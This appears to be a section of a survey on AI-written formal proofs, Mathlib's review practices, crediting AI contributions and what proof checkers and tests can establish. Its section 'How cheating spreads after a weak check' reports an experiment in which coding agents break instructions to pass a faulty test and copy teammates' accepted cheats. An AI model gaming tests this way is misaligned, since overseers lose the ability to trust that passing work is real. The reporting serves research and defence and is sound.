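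The group also tried Tau Ceti's rubrics on AutoIP, slightly adapting them to review a whole library at once. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections to code that Claude Opus 5 had written. Claude accepted slightly over half of them and revised the code. In a new session, the same Claude model applied the same rubrics to the revised code and raised more than 450 new objections. On matters such as naming and generality, an AI reviewer's approval may therefore depend heavily on which model runs the review and when.

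AI reviewers agreed more closely on whether formal statements matched the written mathematics. In an early round, Claude Opus 5 found mismatches in 17 of 224 items. The group then gave each statement its own file, and three later rounds by Claude Opus 5.5 found one mismatch in total. The group partly credits the new layout, but the newer model may also have helped.

Clason and colleagues want people to make the final comparison between formal statements and their written versions. In AutoIP, a person reads the two side by side but does not have to read the proof. The library records who checked each pair, and a pair needs a new check if either text, or anything it relies on, changes. By early November the authors had checked 25 of the 51 theorems that AutoIP states in Lean. Checking Tau Ceti this way would take one person about 15 years of full-time work, at five minutes per declaration.

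## Reviewing, maintaining and crediting work that has passed the checker

Once a proof has passed the checks, people can stop worrying about whether it is correct. They still have to decide whether the code belongs in the project, repair it when Lean or Mathlib changes, and record who wrote it.

### What maintainers do

Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers of the Equational Theories Project to the principal investigator and senior postdocs of a large laboratory experiment. Maintainers need to understand the whole project and make technical decisions, but they spend most of their time organising other people's work. Their duties are to:

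- follow the forum and help newcomers get started
- create tasks and make sure that people take them on
- develop and review the basic definitions and theorems
- review all other code, including the scripts outside Lean
- keep the automation running, which is easier with maintainers in several time zones
- help contributors who get stuck, and suggest shorter proofs
- replace proof steps that are likely to break after an update
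- keep a log, because it is very tedious to reconstruct a project's history from old messages

The project began with a small team that was still working out these duties, and Bolan and colleagues think this led to avoidable mistakes. One was the redundant theory of free magmas. Another was putting the whole initial list of laws in one Lean file, which made some files far too large. Both passed Lean's checks, and both became harder to undo as more code depended on them. Bolan and colleagues advise organisers to set up a team of maintainers before inviting contributors.

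The scripts outside Lean needed attention until the end. On 15 April 2025, a day after the last proof, Mario Carneiro ran a script meant to explain why one law implies another. He entered the law x = y twice, and the script reported a contradiction. It had found one Lean theorem that a certain law does not imply x = y, and another that it does. Both theorems were correct, but the second was only about finite magmas. In *Writing the paper* (2025), Tao asked whether the script was confusing the two kinds of implication, as the theorems' names suggest. Lean's kernel could not have caught this mistake, because the script runs outside Lean.

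The project had no funding. In October 2024, Tao wrote in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming* (Srinivas, 2024) that volunteers could still manage it, but probably not if it doubled in size. He also gave others permission to continue the project if he became unable to run it.

### Why finished proofs break

Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, generalise and reorganise its contents, so code written for one version may not compile with the next. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains that most repairs are simple because only the name of a theorem or file has changed. Mathlib keeps an old theorem name working for several months, and anyone who uses it sees a warning that gives the new name.

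Other failures depend on how the author wrote the proof. This one works but is brittle:

```lean
example (x y : ℕ) (h : x * 2 = y) : x * 2 + 0 = y := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

The tactic `simp` simplifies the goal using a large collection of rules. Here it removes the `+ 0` and leaves `x * 2 = y`. Then `rw [h]` replaces `x * 2` with `y`, which completes the proof. If a later version of Mathlib gave `simp` a rule that turns `x * 2` into `2 * x`, `rw [h]` would fail because it needs to find exactly `x * 2`. The file would no longer compile, even though the theorem would still be true.

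Baanen and colleagues call `simp` a flexible tactic and `rw` a rigid one. A Mathlib linter, a program that checks code for style and common pitfalls, warns when a rigid step follows a flexible one. In the Equational Theories Project, maintainers had to make sure that contributors replaced `simp` in such places with a version that lists its rules, such as `simp only [add_zero]`. New rules in Mathlib then cannot affect the step.

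These repairs add up in a large project such as Claude's Fermat proof. A project can avoid the work by staying on an old version, but Baanen and colleagues warn that contributing its results to Mathlib may then become impossible.

### Why Mathlib refuses correct proofs

The Equational Theories Project could use almost any correct proof that settled an open question. Mathlib's maintainers are more selective because they have to look after accepted work for years. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* tells contributors to ask whether mathematics departments teach or study the material, and whether it falls within the maintainers' interests. The maintainers might later struggle to repair code outside those interests.

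Reviewers also consider whether a result is general enough, fits the rest of the library and will be easy to maintain. A lemma about real numbers may need rewriting if the same proof works for every ordered field. *Rejected PRs* (Yin, 2024) describes well-written contributions that reviewers did not accept, for reasons such as a lack of generality or new definitions without enough justification.

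Anyone may review a pull request, but only a maintainer can give final approval. In the 2025 slides *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang counts 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of them maintainers. There were just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, and The Next Web reported about 3,000 a year later. The blogger thequantummilkman attributes part of the growth to AI coding tools.

Even small contributions can wait a long time for review. On 13 May 2026 the Lean community's dashboard, *The mathlib review queue*, listed a 25-line addition about graphs that had been in the queue for 39 days without a human comment. A proof of Euler's pentagonal number theorem had been in review for 112 days.

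### Mathlib's rules for AI-written code

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, but they must explain which tools they used and how. They must also understand everything the AI wrote and be able to vouch for all the code they submit. Disclosure helps reviewers because AI tools make different mistakes than people do.

According to the contribution guide, AI-written code fell far short of Mathlib's standards as of March 2026. The guide tells people who want to help without learning to write Lean themselves that a pull request would take more of the maintainers' effort than it is worth. This assessment predates Claude's Fermat proof and Tau Ceti, but Asher and Pellegrino later compared libraries and still found Tau Ceti less convenient to build on than Mathlib.

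One pull request in the May queue followed these rules. Its author had used Claude Code for some proofs about polygons, said so in the description, and edited everything the AI had contributed. The pull request was labelled "LLM-generated" and had been in review for 78 days.

### Moving the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa results into Mathlib

The PFR volunteers proved their first theorem in three weeks, but almost three years later they were still moving material into Mathlib. The project's description, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, says that contributors are stabilising the results of the first two phases and adding them to the library. The entropy versions of the theorem cannot be added until Mathlib defines Shannon entropy and the entropic Ruzsa distance, which the proof uses to measure how far apart two random variables are.

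Part of the difficulty may be that the project chose a simple definition of entropy over a more general one. Until Mathlib defines entropy, other projects that need it must depend on the PFR code or write their own definition.

The Equational Theories Project also produced some lemmas suitable for Mathlib. The project could have used Mathlib's class for multiplication, but it defined its own class of magmas because some constructions used ◇ alongside an ordinary multiplication on the same set. Anyone who moves a lemma that uses the project's class to Mathlib therefore has to restate it first.

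### Is the high standard worth the wait?

In February 2026, Buzzard asked what would go wrong with a library of correct but badly written AI proofs. He asked because AI could not solve problems from the Langlands program in Lean when nobody could state them there yet, and Mathlib was growing too slowly to change that soon. He also pointed out that people had proved great theorems in terribly written papers.

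Joseph Myers replied that the excess length of bad code multiplies from one layer to the next. If each layer of a theory is ten times longer than it should be, a result that rests on three layers could be a thousand times longer. Some of this waste later appeared in Claude's Fermat proof, which contained duplicated lemmas. Other users worried about the computing power such a library would need.

They also disagreed about definitions. Buzzard thought people would have to check the important ones but that this would not take much time. Chris Henson, who mostly looks at computer science, said he spent a lot of effort checking any definition written with AI. Wrenna Robson thought the basic question was whether people care what comes after the `:=` in a theorem. They may not need to if the aim is to prove one theorem, but in a library other people have to build on the code and repair it.

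Some mathematicians object to relying on proofs that nobody has understood. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that people who lack it cannot work out what they need to know. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, renew the argument they made with Alan Perlis in the 1970s that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They fear that the volume of AI proofs will use up the attention this takes.

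DeMillo and Lipton write about OpenAI's release of 722 papers, but Mathlib's queue shows the same shortage of attention. They also expect a collection of unread proofs to lead to no further work. Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups is evidence against this, because it builds on Tau Ceti's AI-written definitions.

David Bessis predicts in *The fall of the theorem economy* that formalized mathematics will split into Mathlib, which people can understand, and a library of correct results that they cannot. Some libraries already fall between these two layers. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* collects proofs outside Mathlib's scope and uses linters and language models in place of human review, much as Tau Ceti does.

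### Can AI judge the quality of a proof?

If AI could assess quality reliably, it might shorten Mathlib's queue. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested how well an AI judge assesses quality, using 218 definitions and theorems, each from a different Mathlib pull request. The judge separately scored the first version of each, which reviewers had sent back, and the version they accepted. It was not told that the other version existed. It could make up to 20 tool calls to search Mathlib as the library stood at the time.

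The judge gave a score from 1 to 10 on each of five measures:

- use of results already in the library
- use of suitable automatic tactics
- clear structure
- quality of the statement
- agreement with Mathlib's conventions

A program combined these into one score. The judge counted as agreeing with the reviewers if the accepted version scored higher, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Cost per pair |
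|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

In one case, a contributor wrote out a proof about closed maps, which are functions that send closed sets to closed sets. Mathlib already had the result, and the accepted version used it in one line, `H.restrictPreimage s`. Every judge marked down the first version in every run. The free magmas in the Equational Theories Project were the same kind of duplication, so such a judge might have caught that mistake early.

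The judges were too inconsistent to decide what to merge. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same code, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. Claude Sonnet 5 had also helped select the pairs, which might have favoured it as a judge. Caldwell suggests that a more consistent judge could help AI authors improve their code before a person reviews it.

Maintainers must also decide whether to merge a pull request at all, which is harder than choosing the better of two versions. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish pull requests that were ready to merge from others that compiled but that people later revised or never merged. The models struggled, even when they worked as agents. A well-written pull request can still be outside Mathlib's scope, which a comparison of two versions would not test.

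AI can also try to improve the code. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes agents that rework AI-written proofs into parts that other people can reuse. The evaluation used an AI judge, whose rankings matched those of human reviewers on 75% of the sampled theorems. Kim Morrison has built an experimental AI reviewer for Mathlib, mentioned in *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026).

### From a collective pseudonym to 34 names

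The Polymath projects published their papers under the name D.H.J. Polymath, with a link to a web page where participants could list themselves. Tao first leaned towards something similar for the Equational Theories Project. The project would be the author, so contributors would not have to vouch personally for a report they might not have checked.

Carneiro saw little difference between a pseudonym and no credit. He recalled a talk arguing that the Polymath name had in practice directed attention to the famous people leading the project. Some of the participant records were also no longer available. Tao added that many contributors, including himself, could not count Polymath papers in their universities' internal reviews because of authorship rules. Carneiro called this even more devastating for people early in their careers.

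Amir Livne Bar-on suggested credits like those at the end of a film, which show who did what. Srinivas worried that an unusual format would be risky for young researchers, and that repeating people's names under several headings could again leave less famous contributors unnoticed. Tao proposed an ordinary alphabetical list of authors, with the detailed credits elsewhere.

The finished paper lists 34 authors, at least five of whom have no institutional affiliation. A companion document describes each author's work using CRediT, a standard set of 14 categories for contributions to research. Contributors registered as authors by opening a pull request that described their own work. More than fifty people had contributed, and the paper thanks those not listed as authors, a few of them by name.

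Tao suggested publishing in the new *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, but Srinivas thought an established journal would do more for the careers of most junior academics.

### Who answers for 100,000 lines that nobody has read?

Bolan and colleagues cite a European Mathematical Society code of practice under which all authors share responsibility for a paper. Srinivas argued that shared responsibility does not scale, because no author could be sure that every contribution was sound when a single pull request might add 100,000 lines.

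Lean removes most of the burden of vouching for a paper, since authors don't have to vouch for proofs that the kernel has checked. They still have to answer for the paper's statements, definitions, scripts and text. Tao at one point suggested that only volunteers willing to vouch for the report should be its authors. This would make clear who is responsible, but people who had done much of the work might not get authorship. A record of each person's contributions gives them credit and shows readers who worked on each part.

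Mathlib's stricter rule for AI-written code requires submitters to understand all of it. The rule suits a library whose code people will read and change, but it would have kept out much of what the Equational Theories Project needed, because nobody could understand all of 100,000 lines of generated proofs.

### The work of a banned contributor

Srinivas also asked what would happen to the authorship of someone permanently banned from the project. If that person remained an author, the others would have to deal with them while writing the paper, and some might prefer to withdraw. Tao suggested leaving the person off the author list and out of the writing, but naming them in an appendix as a former contributor. He called this uncomfortable but perhaps viable.

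The project's code has an Apache 2.0 licence. Tao took this to mean that contributors cannot withdraw permission to use their work, and got the same answer from an AI model. On that reading, the project could keep the code. Removing proofs that had passed the checks would not make the results more reliable. It might help the project's reputation, but other people might then have to prove the same lemmas again.

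### How to credit AI

The Equational Theories paper credits ChatGPT with guessing a set of simplification rules and links to the conversation, but does not list it as an author. By 2026, AI was contributing far more. That January, in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, Tao (2026) asked contributors to a project on the prime number theorem how they should report AI use. One reason was to help people training future models tell human code from AI code.

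Henson recommended naming the AI as a co-author of each change in the repository's history. Claude can do this automatically, and Mathlib's contributors had done it by hand for Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic. Pietro Monticone kept more detailed notes, recording, for example, where Aristotle had disproved a statement that a person then corrected. Eric Vergo published the whole log of a session in which Claude wrote a proof, but thought publishing logs should not be compulsory because many tools cannot produce them.

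Contributors cannot always tell what AI use to disclose. Alex Kontorovich said he used Claude mostly to look up theorem names and syntax, then pasted the relevant parts into his code. He asked whether the result was AI-generated or still his own.

Disclosing AI use in each pull request works well when AI has written little of the code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a group project whose members describe its 35,600 lines as mostly human-written and identify a single pull request containing code from Aristotle. But *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that authors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that open-source maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. The maintainers sometimes relied on intuition, so some of the code may not have come from AI. The figure is also weak evidence about people who submit good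 work.

Naming the tool does not settle how much credit the person using it deserves, either. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes someone who chooses a problem, guides an AI through hundreds or thousands of prompts and selects the final argument, while the AI writes the mathematics. He has set up a website where mathematicians can discuss such results, correct them and work out who contributed what.

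People who turn an AI proof into good library code may get little recognition for it. In the discussion Buzzard started, Chris Birkbeck worried that others would say an AI had already done the work. He thought this could discourage people from contributing to Mathlib.

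## Which of these practices carry over to other work done by AI

Bolan and colleagues end their paper with a list of things that helped the Equational Theories Project succeed. Some would help any large collaboration, but others worked only because Lean checked every proof. The left-hand column gives their list, and the right-hand column shows what would change without a proof checker:

| What helped the project | What would change |
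|---|---|
| A clear goal, with numbers that measure progress | The numbers might include wrong answers |
| Tasks that people can do independently | Contributors would have to check the parts they build on |
| Few prerequisites for taking part | Experts would have to find the beginners' mistakes |
| Questions of very different difficulty, so partial progress counts | Someone would have to confirm each partial result |
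| One forum, one repository and one set of rules | Very little |
| Tools for exploring the unfinished map | Very little, though the map might contain mistakes |
| Existing software that suits the problem | People would have to trust its output |
| Openness to new methods | Someone would have to judge each unfamiliar method |

Contributors could start their own lines of work without asking the organisers, and a later contributor introduced a theory the first participants had not known. Nobody had to decide in advance whether to trust a new method, because a wrong proof would not compile. The Polymath projects also had a central forum and welcomed new ideas, but somebody had to read every contribution.

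### Four conditions for doing without trust

A project can accept work without trusting its author if four conditions hold, as they do for a Lean proof of a fixed statement:

1. Someone can write the request exactly.
2. Checking the result costs much less than producing it.
3. It is hard to pass the check without doing the job.
4. People can remove a bad part without damaging the rest.

Some simple requests meet all four. If someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, finding 83 and 97 takes some searching, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. If the answer is wrong, the person who asked can discard it and ask again.

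A request for the shortest route through 1,000 cities is just as exact, but it may fail the second condition because confirming that no shorter route exists can be about as hard as finding the route.

A request can also be exact and cheap to check, but easy to satisfy without doing the job. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and asks only for a proof that the output is in order:

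```lean
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

This program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which is always in order, so the proof is correct and Lean accepts it. To rule out such programs, the request must also include `(lazySort xs).Perm xs`, which means the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

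### Proving that software does not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project with Theorem, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source code, meaning it runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if they crash.

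A fuzzer needs an entry point, a short function that passes each input to the code under test. For an image decoder, it could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decode_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Four bytes already allow about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of longer inputs, whereas a proof can cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, and it found some that had gone unnoticed for years.

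This request is exact because "no crash" has a precise meaning in a mathematical model of the computer. The project used a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Checking the proofs also takes much less work than producing them. The proofs run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), or a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Nobody could read that many lines, but a proof assistant can check them automatically.

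The third condition is only partly met. A proof that an image decoder never crashes cannot show that a bug fix left the library working, because a decoder that rejected every image would never crash either. Somebody has to run other tests or read the fix.

As for the fourth, maintainers can usually undo a bad fix. But each proof is about one compiled program, so a new version of the library needs a new proof.

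### What the no-crash proofs leave out

A decoder that swapped red and blue could meet this specification, and so could a login program that accepted any password. Programmers call such mistakes logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they break implicit rules about how the software should behave, and rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. To prove that a program has no such bugs, somebody would first have to write down the implicit rules.

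The proofs also don't cover code that no entry point reaches, multithreaded programs, or differences between the model and a real computer. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Both projects verify the compiled program instead of its source code, so readers don't have to trust the compiler.

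Specifications can be much stronger when somebody can state what the program should do. *libshrincs* (2026) describes C code for a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. One proof concerns the security of the scheme's one-time signatures, and another shows that the C code meets the specification in the security proof. Language models wrote most of both proofs under human guidance. The project also has a tutorial to help reviewers who don't know the proof assistant judge whether the definitions describe the intended scheme and whether the theorem gives a useful bound.

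Some software projects have adopted practices from formalized mathematics. Axiom uses comparator to check that its agents prove the theorem they were given, while people review the specification and the translation of the program into Lean. The Ethereum Foundation publishes a set of proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, with a list of everything readers still have to trust. The list includes the theorem statements, their hypotheses and the tools that translate the code into Lean.

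### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no formal specification. Developers rely on tests, which compare the program's answers with known ones in particular cases. Here is a Python function that is supposed to find the median, the middle value of a list once it is in order:

```python
def median(values):
    return values[len(values) // 2]

assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert median([4, 6, 8, 9, 20]) == 8
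```

Both tests pass only because their lists are already in order. For the list 3, 1, 2, the function returns 1, although the median is 2. An honest author could easily make this mistake and write these tests.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much such tests show about AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that grade each solution automatically. METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the pull requests had passed the tests.

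The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a full score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the refused changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

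The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 of the problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one. So in this sample, failing the tests was strong evidence against a change, but passing them was weak evidence that a maintainer would want it.

METR does not conclude that AI cannot write acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually respond to a review, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The reviewers also worked without their usual automatic checks. But the changes were small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), so the maintainers were not simply struggling to understand huge contributions.

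Ordinary code therefore meets the second condition only for the part of the request that the tests cover. People have to judge the rest, and their time is limited. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found with Claude to 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629. People had reviewed the reports before sending them, so the small share of fixes does not mean that most were wrong. Some projects may also have had little time to respond. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic* had already described maintainers as a major bottleneck in May, and quoted the company on how much easier vulnerabilities are to find than to fix.

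A project may have to limit what people send if its maintainers cannot keep up. Mathlib does this by requiring contributors to understand all the AI-written code they submit.

### How cheating spreads after a weak check

METR's maintainers judged each change on its own, but in a shared repository, an accepted change also becomes an example for later contributors, many of whom may be AI agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what agents do when they see a teammate's cheat succeed. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

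Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, as if a test for addition required 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to change the tests or write special code for the tests' inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test.

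In the team experiments, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. In most conditions, a label showed whether the system had accepted each submission, and the system accepted anything that passed the visible tests.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% cheated even though the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With an empty file, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

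Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that correct code cannot pass. The evidence supports both explanations. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Rejecting a bad contribution but leaving it where agents can read it may therefore only partly solve the problem.

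Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The percentages therefore measure how agents react to an accepted cheat when honest work cannot pass, not how often this happens in real repositories.

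The results still matter in practice for a repository with a weak acceptance test. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. Warnings from honest agents should also reach the team early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had accepted it.

Removing an accepted cheat may not undo its effects, because agents that have seen it may keep cheating on later tasks. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, even though the new problem came with an empty file. Among agents that started both problems with an empty file, 32% cheated on the second. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started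 with an empty file. Restarting agents after a bad contribution might therefore help, though the experiment did not test this directly.

Vaid's agents could report the faulty test, but the system still would not accept their work. On Prove2Me, an agent can settle a false card by disproving it. A project that relies on tests could make honesty easier by counting a justified report of a faulty test as a completed task.

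### Research claims in ordinary prose

A proof in ordinary prose is harder to accept from an untrusted author than a formalized proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, and by early 2026 it had been dealing with AI-generated proofs for months.

Even the request may be imprecise. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Bloom wrote on the Lean forum in December 2025 that he used no AI to collect or transcribe the problems. He wanted the site to remain a "purely human benchmark".

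Prose proofs also do badly on the other conditions. An expert has to read the argument, which may take longer than an AI needed to write it, and a false step can look as convincing as a correct one. If others have already built on the result, someone has to trace everything that depends on the mistake.

The site has published guidance on increasing confidence in an AI-generated proof. Tao recommended it in February 2026, when he expected many claimed solutions, some dubious, to a set of ten challenge problems. He wrote that much of the advice applies beyond Erdős's problems, and drew particular attention to formalizing the argument in Lean.

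He also warned that a Lean proof can be worthless if an AI wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The problems he named include extra axioms, malicious metaprograms and subtle errors in the statement. Errors in the statement are a particular risk when an AI wrote that too, so a person who submits such a proof should start from a statement that someone else has reviewed.

Formalization can make a proof checkable, but Lean cannot check other claims a paper may make, such as whether the result is new, how much people helped the AI or how often the same method fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* summarises Tao's criticisms, from a 2026 lecture, that announcements of AI proofs usually leave out the failures, and often the number of attempts and the computing cost. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether an AI that solved ten problems tried 20 or 1,000.

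Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing carefully what they ask an AI to do. The research group Epoch AI has collected open problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so nobody has to review the AI's proofs. It also has a fixed set of Erdős problems in Lean. Because the set is fixed, researchers can count failures as well as successes.

Experimental research can use similar methods. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome and analysis code, much as an organiser settles the statement of a theorem before inviting proofs. This guards against changing the question afterwards. One command reproduces the study's tables and figures from its data, which guards against copying errors. Neither practice can show that the experiment measured the right thing. In most of the experiments, for example, language models made the final decision on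 what counted as cheating, so readers also have to consider how well those models applied the definition.

### Can better specifications replace review?

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification common. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that machines will have to check correctness because people cannot review all the code that AI produces. The company proposes programs that generate the specification for a whole class of tasks, so that checking more work requires no extra human effort. This seems plausible for translation between programming languages, because the original program can define what the translation must do.

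Others think the hard part then moves into the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalize a software package. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them does not show the rest of the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the main work becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the no-crash proofs illustrate the same point.

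Keles argues that a test exposing a bug gives people something they can reproduce and understand. A proof covers every case, but a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the proof checker can undermine the whole claim. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of talking about "formally verified software".

Both sides agree that people don't need to read a proof once a reliable program has checked it. How much work this saves depends on how long the specification is and how often people can reuse it. The no-crash property is short and applies to all 123 libraries, but only because it doesn't depend on what each library is for. A specification of a correct image decoder would have to describe the image format, and that description would be useless for most other libraries.

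A short specification can sometimes cover much of what users want. For example, the specification for a compression program can require that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. *Who watches the watchers* reports that ten AI agents built and proved an implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library. But a program that left every file unchanged would also return the original, so somebody would have to specify how much smaller the files should become or measure how much smaller they are.

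The parts of a program that people see and use directly are harder to specify. Keles compares a user interface to a car seat, which has to satisfy general guidelines, users' wishes and aesthetic choices that no formula captures. Developers could still prove that a program never deletes a file without asking for confirmation, but they would have to show the confirmation message to users to find out whether people understand it.
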